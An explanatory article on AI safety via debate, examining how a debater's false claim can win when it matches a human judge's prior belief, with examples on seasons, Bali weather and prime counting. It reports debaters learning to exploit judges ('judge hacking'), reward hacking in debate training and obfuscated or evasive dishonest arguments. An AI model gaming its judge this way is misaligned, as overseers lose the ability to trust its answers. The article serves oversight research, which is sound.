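# AI safety via debate when a false opening claim matches what the human judge already believes

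## The debate game and the worry about what judges already believe

AI safety via debate is a method for training AI systems whose work people cannot check for themselves. Two AI systems argue over a question before a judge, either a person or a model standing in for one. The judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things, and training rewards the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method while at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018), and spent a good part of the paper on ways it might fail. The first worry they list is that if one debater opens with a falsehood the judge already believes, the other may be unable to change the judge's mind.

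### The problem debate is meant to solve

A person can teach a system a simple task, such as picking up a block with a robot gripper, by demonstrating it for the system to imitate. Other tasks are too hard to demonstrate but easy to judge. Few people could steer a simulated robot's joints through a backflip, but almost anyone can watch two attempts and pick the better one, and a system can learn from those preferences.

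Both methods fail when the person cannot tell a good result from a bad one. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), the OpenAI blog post that announced debate, Amodei and Irving gave the examples of an agent working in a computer-security environment and one coordinating a large set of industrial robots. An answer in such a field may sound right but contain a flaw that the person rating it would never find. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau and colleagues expect that, more generally, human feedback will become hard to use for steering AI systems once they match or exceed people across a wide range of tasks.

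The proposed solution is to have a second system look for the flaw. Its criticism may also be wrong, so the two systems take turns replying until the dispute is small enough for the human judge to settle. Irving and colleagues compare this with the board game Go. If AlphaZero, a program that plays far better than people do, proposes a move, a novice can't judge it. But the novice can ask another copy of AlphaZero for the best countermove, then ask the first copy for its reply, and continue to the end of the game, when counting the final score takes no great skill.

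### The rules

In its simplest form the game has five steps.

1. Both debaters, Alice and Bob, receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. Alice and Bob take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
5. The game is zero-sum: one debater's win is the other's loss, and each tries to make its own win as likely as possible.

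The judge also needs an instruction on what counts as winning. Irving and colleagues suggest "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

Neither debater has to lie. Alice and Bob choose their own answers and may agree, unlike lawyers or school debaters, who are assigned a side. In experiments, though, researchers often assign one debater the false answer so they can measure how often the honest debater wins. A debater can defeat an argument by showing a flaw in just one of its supporting points. The debate is used only for training, and afterward the system can stop after step 2 and give its opening answer.

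In machine learning, "debate" can also refer to methods in which several models discuss a question and then take a majority vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) distinguishes these methods from debate as a means of oversight, where the outcome depends on persuading a judge.

The proposal rests on one claim about this game, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, both debaters should do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can, and a system that learns to play well should learn to be honest. Irving and colleagues call the claim empirical, meaning it may hold in one setting and fail in another.

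"AI safety via debate" describes informal games at OpenAI that made it seem plausible that the honest side would win. Two players looked at a photograph of a cat or a dog, and a judge who could not see it had to decide which animal it showed. Each player could reveal a single pixel. Suppose the honest player points to the cat's green eye, and the liar explains the green by calling it a blade of grass. The honest player can reply that grass would continue above and below that spot, so the liar has to tell another lie to defend the first. Eventually the two disagree about one pixel, and the judge can look at it. The honest player usually won. However, these were casual games rather than an experiment, and the judges had no stake in whether the animal was a cat.

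### Alaska, Bali and the single path

The paper's main illustration is a debate about where the judge should go on holiday. Alice answers "Alaska" and Bob answers "Bali". Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice then says that the judge can't go to Bali because their passport will not arrive in time. The judge had forgotten this problem, and it puts Alaska ahead. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, she resigns and Bali wins.

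*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019), a later article addressed to social scientists, sketches other ways the debate could have gone. Alice might have objected that Bali is too hot, and Bob might have replied that the judge prefers too hot to too cold. Alice might then have said that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, and Bob might have replied that it is January. Other objections concern the cost, the length of the flight and jet lag, and each has its own replies. All these points, replies and replies to replies make up the argument tree for the question, and an actual debate follows a single path through it. The whole tree determines which answer is right, but for any serious question it is far too large to show to a person.

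The judge can still learn a good deal about the other paths from a single one, provided the players are strong. After Bob says "Bali", a strong Alice picks the objection that Bob will find hardest to answer. If even that one fails, the weaker ones would have failed too. Bob chooses his replies in the same way. Amateurs rely on this reasoning when they watch two Go professionals play one game and conclude that the winner is probably the better player, even though they can't assess the moves.

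The inference holds only if both debaters are good at predicting which lines of argument will succeed and are about equally strong, which is why Irving and colleagues suggest using the same model for both. The rules must also prevent debaters from switching answers. If Alice had replied to "Bali" with "Wait, no... Hawaii!", she should have lost at once, because she would have conceded that Bali is better than Alaska.

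Which objection is hardest to meet depends on the judge. Alice's choice of the passport objection is therefore evidence about how this judge would have decided at the end of the other paths. That amounts to evidence about the truth only if the judge would have decided correctly. Each path ends in a leaf question, which is simple enough for the judge to settle without further argument. In the holiday debate, the leaf question is whether two weeks is soon enough, and nobody has strong feelings about that.

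### What the judge believed beforehand

Irving and colleagues raise the harder case under the heading "Maybe humans believe whatever they want to hear?" Here Alice opens with a falsehood and Bob answers truthfully. In a few sentences, the passage combines three claims that are better considered separately.

One worry is that the judge already believes what Alice says. Suppose the question is whether January is a good month for dry weather in Bali. Alice says yes, and the judge, who has only seen Bali in sunny photographs, agrees with her before Bob has said anything. This alone is not a serious problem, because the game is meant to change the judge's mind. The judge in the holiday debate easily switched from Bali to Alaska and back. If Bob says that January falls in the rainy season and the judge accepts it, the debate is over.

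The next claim is that Bob's argument may depend on a disputed premise, a statement that both debaters know to be true but the judge does not accept. For example, Bob might explain that the monsoon brings rain to Bali at that time of year, and the judge, who associates monsoons with India, might think he is making it up. Bob can argue for the premise, but doing so uses up some of his statements, and the argument may rest on something else that the judge rejects. He can't try one reason after another until something works, as a patient friend would, because he has only one line of argument and loses if he abandons it.

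The last claim is that people are subject to belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows from the premises. They therefore tend to accept bad arguments for conclusions that sound right and reject good arguments for conclusions that sound wrong. *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983) reports the classic experiments, in which belief and logic had equally substantial effects on people's judgments.

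Belief bias makes the other two problems worse. A judge without it might doubt Bob's claim about the monsoon but still see that, if the claim is true, Alice is wrong about January, so the judge would know which fact to check. A judge with a strong belief bias starts from Bob's conclusion, finds a wet January in Bali absurd, and infers that something must be wrong with his reasoning.

A judge who already believes Alice's false claim confidently rules for the wrong side. People usually expect a judge who is less capable than the debaters to fail differently, by being unable to follow the debate. Elsewhere in the paper, Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, in which the judge hardly knows what the words mean. That judge may have to admit ignorance, which they consider acceptable, but they fear a lie that succeeds.

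They answered that debate should work for judges above some threshold of ability, but whether people meet that threshold was an open question. Seven years later, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) wrote in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* that evaluations of debate had still not considered what judges believed beforehand.

### Rejected truths and unexamined falsehoods

A judge's beliefs can decide a debate in two ways, and discussions of the worry often fail to distinguish them. The judge may reject a true premise that Bob needs, or may hold a false premise that neither debater attacks.

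In the monsoon example, the judge rejects a true statement. Bob knows what the obstacle is, argues about it and loses. But the transcript at least records the disagreement, so anyone who reads it later can see which statement the judge rejected and check it.

A falsehood that neither debater examines leaves no trace in the debate. Irving and Askell found an example when they tried debates between experts on a question in theoretical computer science. The judge, a layperson, watched a whole debate and picked the liar as the honest debater after misunderstanding the question. The mistake was easy to correct, but the honest debater didn't know what the judge was thinking and so never corrected it. In the next debate, Irving and Askell let a judge ask questions throughout.

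In that instance the honest debater did not know about the false belief. A debater may also know about it and have no reason to bring it up. Suppose the judge wrongly thinks a nearly expired passport is valid for entering Indonesia, and that Alice has answered "Bali" and Bob "Lombok", the island next door. Bob gains little by mentioning the passport, since the objection rules out his answer as well as Alice's. In principle, a strong debater in Bob's position would avoid this problem by opening with a destination that the objection doesn't rule out. But that works only if the judge would accept Bob's objection.

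As training goes on, a false claim can end up unchallenged because the judge keeps rejecting the true argument against it. Early in training, Bob tries the monsoon argument and loses. After enough losses, he drops it and looks for another point that does better with this judge. From then on, in the transcripts, both debaters and the judge seem to accept that January in Bali is dry.

### Why the judge's errors matter in training

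The debaters in this scheme have no access to the truth apart from the judge's verdict, so they learn to do whatever wins. The pattern of a judge's mistakes therefore matters more than their number. If a judge picks the wrong winner one time in five, at random, honesty still wins 80% of the time and training still pushes the debaters towards it. But if the judge makes a systematic error, one that recurs every time a given question comes up, the honest answer to that question never wins, and more training only teaches the debaters the error more thoroughly.

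The one machine-learning experiment in the 2018 paper shows this on a small scale. The judge was an image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. When the pixels were random, the judge was right 59.4% of the time and its mistakes were scattered across the digits. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, accuracy rose to 88.9%, but the lies that still succeeded were concentrated on 8 and 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to a rule that let players reveal only pixels in the digit's stroke. The honest player therefore could not rule out an 8 by revealing a blank spot where an 8 would have ink. Bob is in much the same position when the judge will not accept his best premise.

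Training with language models gives similar results. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. With no opponent, the model learned to exploit the judge, and its reward kept rising while its answers got worse. Adding a critic largely prevented this, but only after the researchers capped the length of the criticisms. Without a cap, the critic wrote more and more and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long answers. They think that hacking the judge "is probably the default result" of debate training unless developers restrict the players. A debater can also learn to exploit a judge's beliefs about the question under debate, because they are as repeatable as a preference for long answers.

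There is some evidence that models lean towards a judge's opinions anyway. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, measured what models believed about a set of subjective questions and then let them choose a side. The models tended to pick the side that suited the judge's persona over the one that matched their own earlier answers. The questions had no correct answers, so agreeing with the judge was not an error, but on a factual question it could be. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, call it "judge hacking" when advanced systems exploit a judge's beliefs and biases.

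If the judge holds a false belief firmly enough, the debaters may stop disagreeing about it. Alice and Bob are usually the same model, and the rules let them give the same answer. Once that model has learned that the false answer wins, both debaters will open with it and neither will gain by objecting. Users see only the opening answer, so they will receive the judge's mistake from a system that may well have the information to correct it.

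## How a premise the judge rejects goes untested in a single line of argument

One example is a debate over why summer is hotter than winter. The judge lives in the northern hemisphere and thinks, as many people do, that Earth is closer to the Sun in summer. Alice gives this as her answer. Bob correctly answers that Earth's axis is tilted, so in June the northern hemisphere gets longer days and more direct sunlight. Earth's distance from the Sun varies by about 3% over the year, but Earth is closest in early January.

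Bob replies that Earth is closest to the Sun in January. If the judge accepts this, Alice loses, because January is the middle of the northern winter. Both debaters know it is true, but the judge has never heard it, and the cold in January seems like a good reason to doubt it. That reasoning is circular, since it assumes that cold weather means a distant Sun, but the judge is unlikely to notice.

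### Silence and denial

Alice can now ignore the January claim and next say something the judge will like, for example that your hand gets warmer as you move it towards a fire. This is true, so Bob can't refute it. At the end, the judge compares a familiar explanation with a strange claim about January and picks the familiar one. Unlike the liar in the cat-and-dog game, Alice needs no further lies, because the judge already doubts the statement that would expose her.

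Her other option is to deny the premise and say that Earth is nearest the Sun in July. That is riskier, because Bob can then support the premise with something the judge accepts. Most people know that Australians celebrate Christmas in summer. The two hemispheres are practically the same distance from the Sun at any moment, so distance can't explain why one is hot while the other is cold. This doesn't prove that Earth is nearest in January, but it refutes Alice's explanation and removes the judge's reason for doubting the premise. If the judge still wants evidence about the date, Bob can point to photographs of the Sun taken through the same lens in January and July, which show a disc about 3% wider in January.

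Alice therefore does better to stay silent, if the rules let her.

A stronger Bob would have opened with Australia and never mentioned the closest approach. Training should teach him to do this, since it rewards him for predicting what this judge will accept. The seasons question makes this easier because it has a short refutation that uses only facts the judge already believes.

Other questions may not offer evidence as convenient as Australia or the photographs. Suppose Bob had neither. He could point out that about 186 days pass from the March equinox to the September one, but only about 179 from September to March, because Earth moves faster when it is nearer the Sun. The judge can count the days on a calendar but has to take the claim about speed on trust, so Bob has replaced one disputed premise with another. Some premises may have no support that fits into a debate. Buhl and colleagues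 worry that people or systems might know certain truths only through rules of thumb learned from many examples, and that no chain of deductive steps would establish those truths for a judge.

### When the debate ends too soon

Suppose the rules allow three statements after the opening answers. Alice talks about the fire, Bob says that Earth is nearest the Sun in January, and Alice denies it. The judge now has two contradictory claims about a date and no evidence for either, so the judge relies on prior belief. With a fourth statement, Bob would have brought up Australia and probably won.

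Irving and colleagues wanted a debate to continue until one debater resigns, having nothing left that might change the judge's mind, even if the judge already feels ready to decide. They also suggested detecting debates that are too short by asking for the judge's opinion after different statements and checking whether it is still changing at the end. That test would miss the problem here, because the judge agrees with Alice after each of the three statements and the debate looks settled. The judge's opinion can be steady because the arguments have run out, or because Bob has not yet reached anything the judge believes.

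A judge who decides when to end the debate may end it too early. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people debated questions about science fiction stories that the judge had not read. The judge could ask for another round for a small penalty. In 33% of the cases where the judge chose the wrong answer, the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after switching sides, so the debaters had no chance to answer the judge's final reasoning.

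Those judges started with almost no opinion. In 91% of the debates, they initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. Under the study's scoring rule, someone with a firm prior belief has less reason to keep listening. A judge who assigned probability *p* to the correct answer and asked for *t* extra rounds scored log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*. A judge who is 99.5% sure will, by their own estimate, score about −0.045 on average by stopping now. Asking for one more round scores at best −0.05, even if that round is certain to reveal the answer. So a judge who is confident and wrong would be following the incentives by ending the debate before Bob gets to Australia.

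Without the penalty for extra rounds, the debaters could eventually have shown the judge the whole story, and the experiment would no longer have tested whether debate helps someone who knows less than the debaters. Any practical scheme will have a similar limit because human time is expensive.

### When neither debater attacks the judge's belief

So far Bob has wanted to correct the judge, but he may have no reason to. In the case of the nearly expired passport, the objection would have ruled out his own answer as well as Alice's. He may even benefit from leaving a false belief uncorrected.

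Suppose the judge lives in Sydney and also thinks that summer comes when Earth is closest to the Sun. The question this time is whether Earth is closer in January or July. Bob truthfully answers January, and the judge agrees at once, because January is summer in Sydney. If Bob explained that distance has little to do with the seasons, he would remove the judge's reason for agreeing with him. He wins by saying nothing about it, and the verdict is correct. But the judge still holds the false theory and will bring it to the next debate, which may be about why summers are hot. Each debate is a separate game, and neither player is rewarded for improving the beliefs the judge brings to the next one.

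A falsehood can also survive because both debaters believe it. The two are usually copies of one model, so if that model has absorbed from its training text the idea that Earth's distance from the Sun causes the seasons, both copies have it. Irving and colleagues propose letting each debater see the other's internal activations, which they think would make intentional lies trivial to discover. This doesn't help with an honest mistake that both copies share.

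Assigning one copy to defend the truth may not be enough either. In their 2025 study of subjective questions, Carro and colleagues point out that a debater that sincerely believes a false answer can argue for it as effectively as its opponent argues for the true one. They also found that models were more persuasive when defending views they had already expressed. If this holds for factual questions, a model that believes the distance theory would argue poorly for the tilt of Earth's axis.

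Most of the evidence on shared errors comes from a different kind of debate, in which several models discuss a question and try to agree. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) summarises earlier theoretical work which found that agents with the same architecture or training data make correlated errors, so a wrong majority can dominate the discussion. *Remember and Reweight* (2026) describes how, when most agents start with the same wrong answer, the discussion tends to amplify the mistake, and agents that started with the right answer gradually give it up.

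*Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) compared the majority answer of three agents before and after discussion. Accuracy improved only slightly, while the share of questions on which all three agreed on a wrong answer consistently rose. That rise may be smaller in a zero-sum game, because a debater gains nothing by giving in to an opponent it can beat. But these agents began with some disagreement, whereas two copies of one model may begin with none.

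Using two different models would reduce the overlap. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) finds that different language models tend to make different mistakes, and that ideal collaboration between two of them would cut errors by 18% to 77%, depending on the pair and the task. That calculation counts a question as solved whenever either model is right. In a debate, this would require a judge who always sides with the correct model, which a judge who already believes the wrong answer won't do. Two different models are also harder to match in strength.

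### Treating agreement as settled

Alice could not stay silent if the judge had to treat any claim the opponent doesn't challenge as established. Once Bob said that Earth is nearest the Sun in January, she would have to either dispute it, which would let Bob bring in his evidence, or accept a fact that ruins her explanation.

Irving and colleagues use this idea in their example of an enormous proof that the judge cannot understand. Alice says that a particular lemma on page 1729 contains the first mistake. Bob says that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem, and they argue until they reach one small inference in category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. They agree that the free functor from sets to groups is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique, but Alice denies the conclusion that the free functor is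 unique. The judge does not know what a functor is, but can see that if there is only one forgetful functor and it has only one left adjoint, there can be only one free functor. Alice therefore loses. She cannot go back and reject one of the three premises, because she committed herself at the start to where the first mistake was.

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup* (2020), a report on debate experiments at OpenAI, turned this into an instruction for judges, who should assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest and can therefore take anything both debaters agree on as true. They acknowledge that the assumption may be false, but argue that it only has to produce the right incentives. If an honest debater beats every dishonest strategy more than half the time, honesty is the best way to play, and it doesn't matter how the judge would rule between two liars. They had not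 worked out how the assumption would affect the training of real models, where both debaters may well be dishonest for a while.

*Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, an essay on the theory behind debate, questions the instruction, which requires the judge to accept claims about large computations until an opponent disproves them. The essay calls this strange behaviour for a human judge and considers a judge who evaluates each claim on its merits instead. In the seasons debate, however, the judge goes wrong by doing that, because Bob's statement about January seems false to anyone who holds the distance theory.

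It therefore matters whether a judge with belief bias can follow the agreement rule, and we can't learn this from the category-theory example. The judge there has no prior belief about whether free functors are unique, so intuition doesn't interfere with following the logic. In the seasons debate, the judge has to accept a premise that seems false and follow it to a conclusion that seems absurd. Even a judge who tries to comply may grant that Earth is closest to the Sun in January but decide that the heat takes six months to build up. This preserves Alice's answer without openly breaking the rule, and Bob needs another statement to answer it.

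The rule also makes shared errors worse. If both debaters mistakenly believe that Earth is nearest the Sun in July, neither will challenge the claim, and the judge must treat it as established, even if the judge knows better. The rule therefore suits questions on which the debaters are well informed and the judge is not, but it is dangerous when the debaters may share a misconception or may have learned in training that agreeing with the judge is rewarded.

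### Letting the judge ask questions

When a judge explains their thinking, Bob can respond to it. If the judge in the seasons debate had said "but January is cold", Bob would have known to bring up Australia.

In an expert debate from *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, the honest debater lost because the judge misunderstood. The question was whether two classes of computational problems, PP and BPP, are probably equal. Both classes concern algorithms that make random choices, but they differ in how reliable the algorithm must be. The debaters could cite a short piece of a definition from Wikipedia. Irving and Askell kept the judge's involvement to a minimum because they wanted to show the transcript to other laypeople, and they worried that tone of voice or facial expressions would reveal who was lying. Limiting the judge's involvement also hid the judge's mistake from the honest debater.

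In the next debate, on how fast quantum computers can solve a standard problem in logic, the judge could now ask questions, and asked what the technical terms meant and whether an algorithm had to be fast in every case or only on average. Several other people then read the transcript, and all the judges identified the honest debater. This is encouraging but weak evidence. The topic had changed along with the rules, so the questions may not explain the result, and Irving and Askell say the transcripts are illustrations, not data.

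Questions may also help less when the judge holds a false belief. The judge in the quantum debate knew that they didn't understand the terms, but a judge who is sure that summer happens because the Sun is nearer has no reason to ask about it. Requiring judges to state their reasoning, whether or not they feel confused, may be more useful. Michael and colleagues did something similar by letting judges write up to 750 characters of feedback on every turn, including how they interpreted the debate so far, and by showing debaters the probability the judge gave to each answer.

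The honest side may still not use the information. In 46% of the judges' mistakes, the debater with the correct answer had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. Michael and colleagues expect stronger debaters to make fewer such errors. But the judge's comments also help Alice. If the judge writes that the January claim sounds wrong, Alice learns that she can safely leave it alone.

Irving and colleagues expect that people will be too slow to judge every debate used in training, so they propose training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it decide most cases. If that model only produces a verdict, the debaters will do most of their training without a judge's questions and comments. To supply these, the model would also have to imitate what the person would have said during the debate, including the mistakes.

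### Recursing on one disputed claim

Barnes and colleagues first tried debates in ordinary text, with two people taking turns writing statements of up to 350 characters. They found that a dishonest debater had many ways to avoid an awkward point. Most of their later questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short but confusing problems. One problem is whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The debates did not work reliably even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them.

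The dishonest debater often ignored questions, and the judge lost track of which objections still needed an answer. In one exchange, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if an iceberg's density varied from place to place. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand, asked what "varying" meant, and added a question of their own to take control of the conversation. The two sides tended to repeat the most persuasive parts of their cases instead of narrowing their disagreement. A dishonest debater could also divide the problem up misleadingly and then make statements that were individually true. Alice's remark about the fire has a similar effect.

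Their solution was to make the debaters recurse, which means choosing one disputed claim and devoting the whole next round to it. In each round, both debaters support their positions with two to four short claims and then write objections to each other's arguments. A debater must either concede an objection, which adds it to their own argument, or challenge it. The next round is about one of the challenged objections. The debate ends when there are no more challenges or it reaches a fixed depth. The judge then decides the last, narrow dispute, and whoever wins it wins the debate.

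Under these rules, Alice can't ignore Bob's objection that Earth is closest to the Sun in January. If she concedes the point, her argument now includes the fact that refutes it. If she challenges it, the next round is only about the date of Earth's closest approach. Bob can then use the photographs of the Sun, and talk of fires is irrelevant. The judge may find it easier to be fair about a date than about the cause of summer, although the distance theory still makes July sound like the right answer.

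The outcome also depends on which objection the debate follows. Barnes and colleagues had not settled how to choose it, so to be cautious they let the dishonest debater decide. If Bob raises one objection based on Australia and another based on January, Alice will challenge both and pick January, because the judge's prior belief favours her there. Bob should therefore leave out any objection he can't defend before this judge, even if it is true.

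Recursion also exposed a problem with ambiguous language. Each argument had to fit into 250 characters, and a dishonest debater could write something vague and decide later what it meant. For example, Alice claims that Earth is nearer the Sun "in summer". If she means the southern summer, the claim is true but doesn't explain why July is hot in Europe. If she means the northern summer, the claim would explain the heat but is false. When Bob attacks the claim, she can say she meant the southern summer, and when he attacks the explanation, she can switch back to the northern one.

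To prevent this, Barnes and colleagues introduced cross-examination. Bob may question a copy of Alice from the moment she made the statement, before she knew which part he would attack. He asks which hemisphere she meant and shows the judge the answer. If copies give different answers, he shows the judge the inconsistency instead. Because human debaters can't be copied, Barnes and colleagues proposed substitutes for them, such as going back to an earlier round and replaying the debate. They found the method promising in several practical examples but did not report a controlled test.

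Cross-examination exposes inconsistency, so it does less against a lie that Alice tells consistently and the judge already believes. If every copy of Alice says that Earth is nearest the Sun in July, Bob has committed her to that claim, but he still has to persuade the judge that it is false.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

Recursion also depends on Bob knowing where Alice's argument goes wrong. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, report that a dishonest debater can often construct an obfuscated argument, which is so long and complicated that neither debater can find the faulty step, even though both know the conclusion is false. Their simplified example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that mathematicians know is not prime although nobody has found its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. One of these claims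 must be false, but Bob can't say which without learning something about the factors. He can only insist that there is a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest critic could say the same about a valid proof. Barnes and Christiano could construct such arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying, and they had no solution. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still lists obfuscated arguments among the remaining problems. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) offers a partial remedy. Its rules protect against obfuscated lies and let an honest debater win with a stable argument, roughly one whose conclusion survives small errors in assessing its parts. If a true answer has only unstable arguments, the rules reject them because they can't distinguish them from false ones. A judge who already believes Alice has even less reason to accept Bob's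 word that her argument contains a mistake he can't find.

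## What the complexity argument says about a threshold for judges

Irving and colleagues had a theoretical reason to think debate would work with a good enough judge. It comes from computational complexity theory, which sorts problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm and worked out which questions a debate could then settle.

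### P, NP and PSPACE

A problem is in the class P if some algorithm solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question, such as its square or cube. For example, checking whether a list of names is in alphabetical order is in P. Computer scientists call these algorithms polynomial-time and roughly equate them with practical ones.

NP contains the problems for which a polynomial-time algorithm can check a "yes" answer, given the right hint. For example, working out by hand whether 8,051 has a factor between 2 and 90 takes a while, but anyone told to try 83 can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051.

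PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. One example is counting the primes up to a large number. A computer can test the numbers one at a time and keep only a running total, so it needs little memory, even though there are 2ⁿ numbers of up to *n* binary digits to test. PSPACE includes everything in NP, and NP includes everything in P. Most computer scientists think that PSPACE is larger than NP and that NP is larger than P, but nobody has proved either claim.

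The three classes correspond to three ways of using a judge. Let *H* be a polynomial-time algorithm that takes a statement *q* and outputs 1 for true or 0 for false. If *H* works alone, it can solve only problems in P. Irving and colleagues compare this to supervised learning, in which a system imitates the answers people give.

If a system may first offer a hint *x* for the judge to check, the formula is ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*), which means "there is an *x* for which *H* outputs 1". This gives the complexity class NP, and the analogous AI system proposes solutions and learns from people's ratings.

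Debate adds an opponent. The formula for two statements is ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*), where ∀*y* means "for every *y*". Alice wins if she can find a statement *x* that makes the judge say yes whatever Bob replies. Further turns lengthen the formula:

∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ ∀*x*₃ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, …)

If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, formulas of this kind cover all of PSPACE. A judge who can solve only problems in P on their own can therefore settle much harder ones by watching two perfect players debate.

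### A judge made to order

Theorem 1 of the 2018 paper covers any problem in PSPACE. Irving and colleagues write that "we can choose a polynomial time judge" with whom optimal play, in a debate of polynomially many steps, solves the problem. A textbook result shows that every problem in PSPACE can be written in the form of the long formula above, with some polynomial-time *H* at the end, and the proof uses that *H* as the judge.

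The proof starts from a problem and builds a judge to fit it. The judge for a game of Go has to know the rules and count the score, while the judge for counting primes has to add and to test whether one number is prime. The theorem does not cover a particular person, with particular beliefs, who has to judge whatever question comes up.

"Polynomial-time" also limits only how long the judge works. An algorithm that always outputs 1 is faster than any useful judge, and Alice wins every debate in front of it. Optimal play before a given judge *H* always leads to a definite answer, which is the value of the formula with that *H* in it, but whether that answer is true depends on *H*.

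In their passage on belief bias, Irving and colleagues write that the PSPACE argument indicates "some threshold of judge performance" beyond which only the debaters' capacity limits debate in practice. This doesn't follow from Theorem 1 without further assumptions. Judging ability would have to be a single quantity, so that a judge who is good enough for one question is good enough for the rest, and debates would have to reach the right answer more often as that ability increased. Even then, people might fall below the threshold, as Irving and colleagues acknowledge.

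The paper is more cautious elsewhere. It calls the complexity results "analogies only", and its conclusion describes the judges in the theory as "limited but free of error". The theorem does not cover a judge who already believes Alice's false claim, because that judge is limited in a different way, by a mistaken belief.

### How little the judge has to do

The argument for a threshold is better if we add to Theorem 1 that any problem in PSPACE can be translated into a question about a logical formula. A single judge who evaluates such formulas correctly could then judge debates about all of these problems, and that judge needs very little skill. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how many bits of a debate a judge must read to reach the right verdict.

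Suppose a circuit of logic gates, each combining two bits, would settle the question. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1.

1. Alice writes down the output of every gate in the circuit.
2. Bob either accepts the whole computation or points to one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs.
3. The judge reads which gate Bob chose, then reads Alice's values for its output and its two inputs, and checks that they fit.

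For a circuit with *s* gates, the judge reads log₂(*s*) + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million gates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the number of bits the judge must read grows only logarithmically with the length of the input for every problem an efficient debate can decide.

Almost anyone can learn to check an AND gate. If judging required nothing else, people would be well above the threshold.

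But the judge has to get that one check right. A judge might firmly believe that AND gives 1 when its inputs are 1 and 0. Alice can then find an AND gate with those inputs that affects the result, write 1 as its output, and compute everything after it correctly. When Bob points to that gate, the judge sees nothing wrong with it. Bob has no other error to point to, so this one false belief is enough to make him lose the debate.

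The theory also assumes that the judge can read the input directly. In the debate about dry weather in Bali, the input would be January's rainfall, and Bob is trying to change what the judge believes about it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues present the result as strong theoretical support for debate, but they leave several practical questions open, including whether debates between real language models would need as few queries and what happens when the judge is a language model or some other opaque system. Debaters can't use the workings of such a judge the way they can use those of a known circuit.

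### A judge who believes that 91 is prime

Irving and colleagues use counting primes to show how a debate narrows a large question. Alice states how many primes there are in a range and how many of them lie in each half. If her total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then divides that half in the same way, and they continue until they disagree about a single number. The judge adds and subtracts along the way and tests one number at the end.

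Suppose the judge has one false belief, that 91 is prime. It equals 7 × 13, but many people would think it is prime because it isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5. There are 25 primes up to 100. Alice claims there are 26, so she has to count some composite number as prime.

| Range in dispute | Actual primes | Alice's count | How Alice divides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 25 | 26 | 15 in 1–50, 11 in 51–100 |
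| 51–100 | 10 | 11 | 6 in 51–75, 5 in 76–100 |
| 76–100 | 4 | 5 | 2 in 76–88, 3 in 89–100 |
| 89–100 | 2 | 3 | 2 in 89–94, 1 in 95–100 |
| 89–94 | 1 | 2 | 2 in 89–91, 0 in 92–94 |
| 89–91 | 1 | 2 | 1 in 89–90, 1 at 91 |
| 91 | 0 | 1 | |

At each step, Alice gives a count for each half, and the two counts always add up to her total, but only one is correct. Bob picks the half with the incorrect count every time and traces the lie to 91. The judge then wrongly decides that 91 is prime, so Bob loses.

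Bob has played perfectly, and he would also have lost if he had taken Alice's place and told the truth. If an honest Alice says 25, a dishonest Bob can claim that she has missed a prime between 51 and 100 and follow the same path until she has to say that 91 is not prime, at which point the judge rules against her. The debater who answers 26 wins regardless of who goes first, so training would teach both debaters to answer 26.

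The judge in this example is right about 99 of the first 100 numbers. Suppose the range goes up to a million and 91 is still the judge's only mistake. The debate will produce a count that is one too high for every range that starts at 1 and ends anywhere from 91 to a million. Being off by one may not matter when the true count is 78,498. But if the question is whether the number of primes is odd or even, the answer will be wrong for every one of those ranges, although the judge is right about 999,999 numbers in a million.

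Suppose a new rule requires a debater who says a number isn't prime to give two smaller numbers that multiply to it. Bob adds "7 × 13 = 91", the judge checks the multiplication, and Bob wins. If Alice counted a different non-prime as her extra prime, Bob would factor that one too, so she does best to answer 25. A liar can't use the rule to deny that 89 is prime, because its only factors are 1 and itself.

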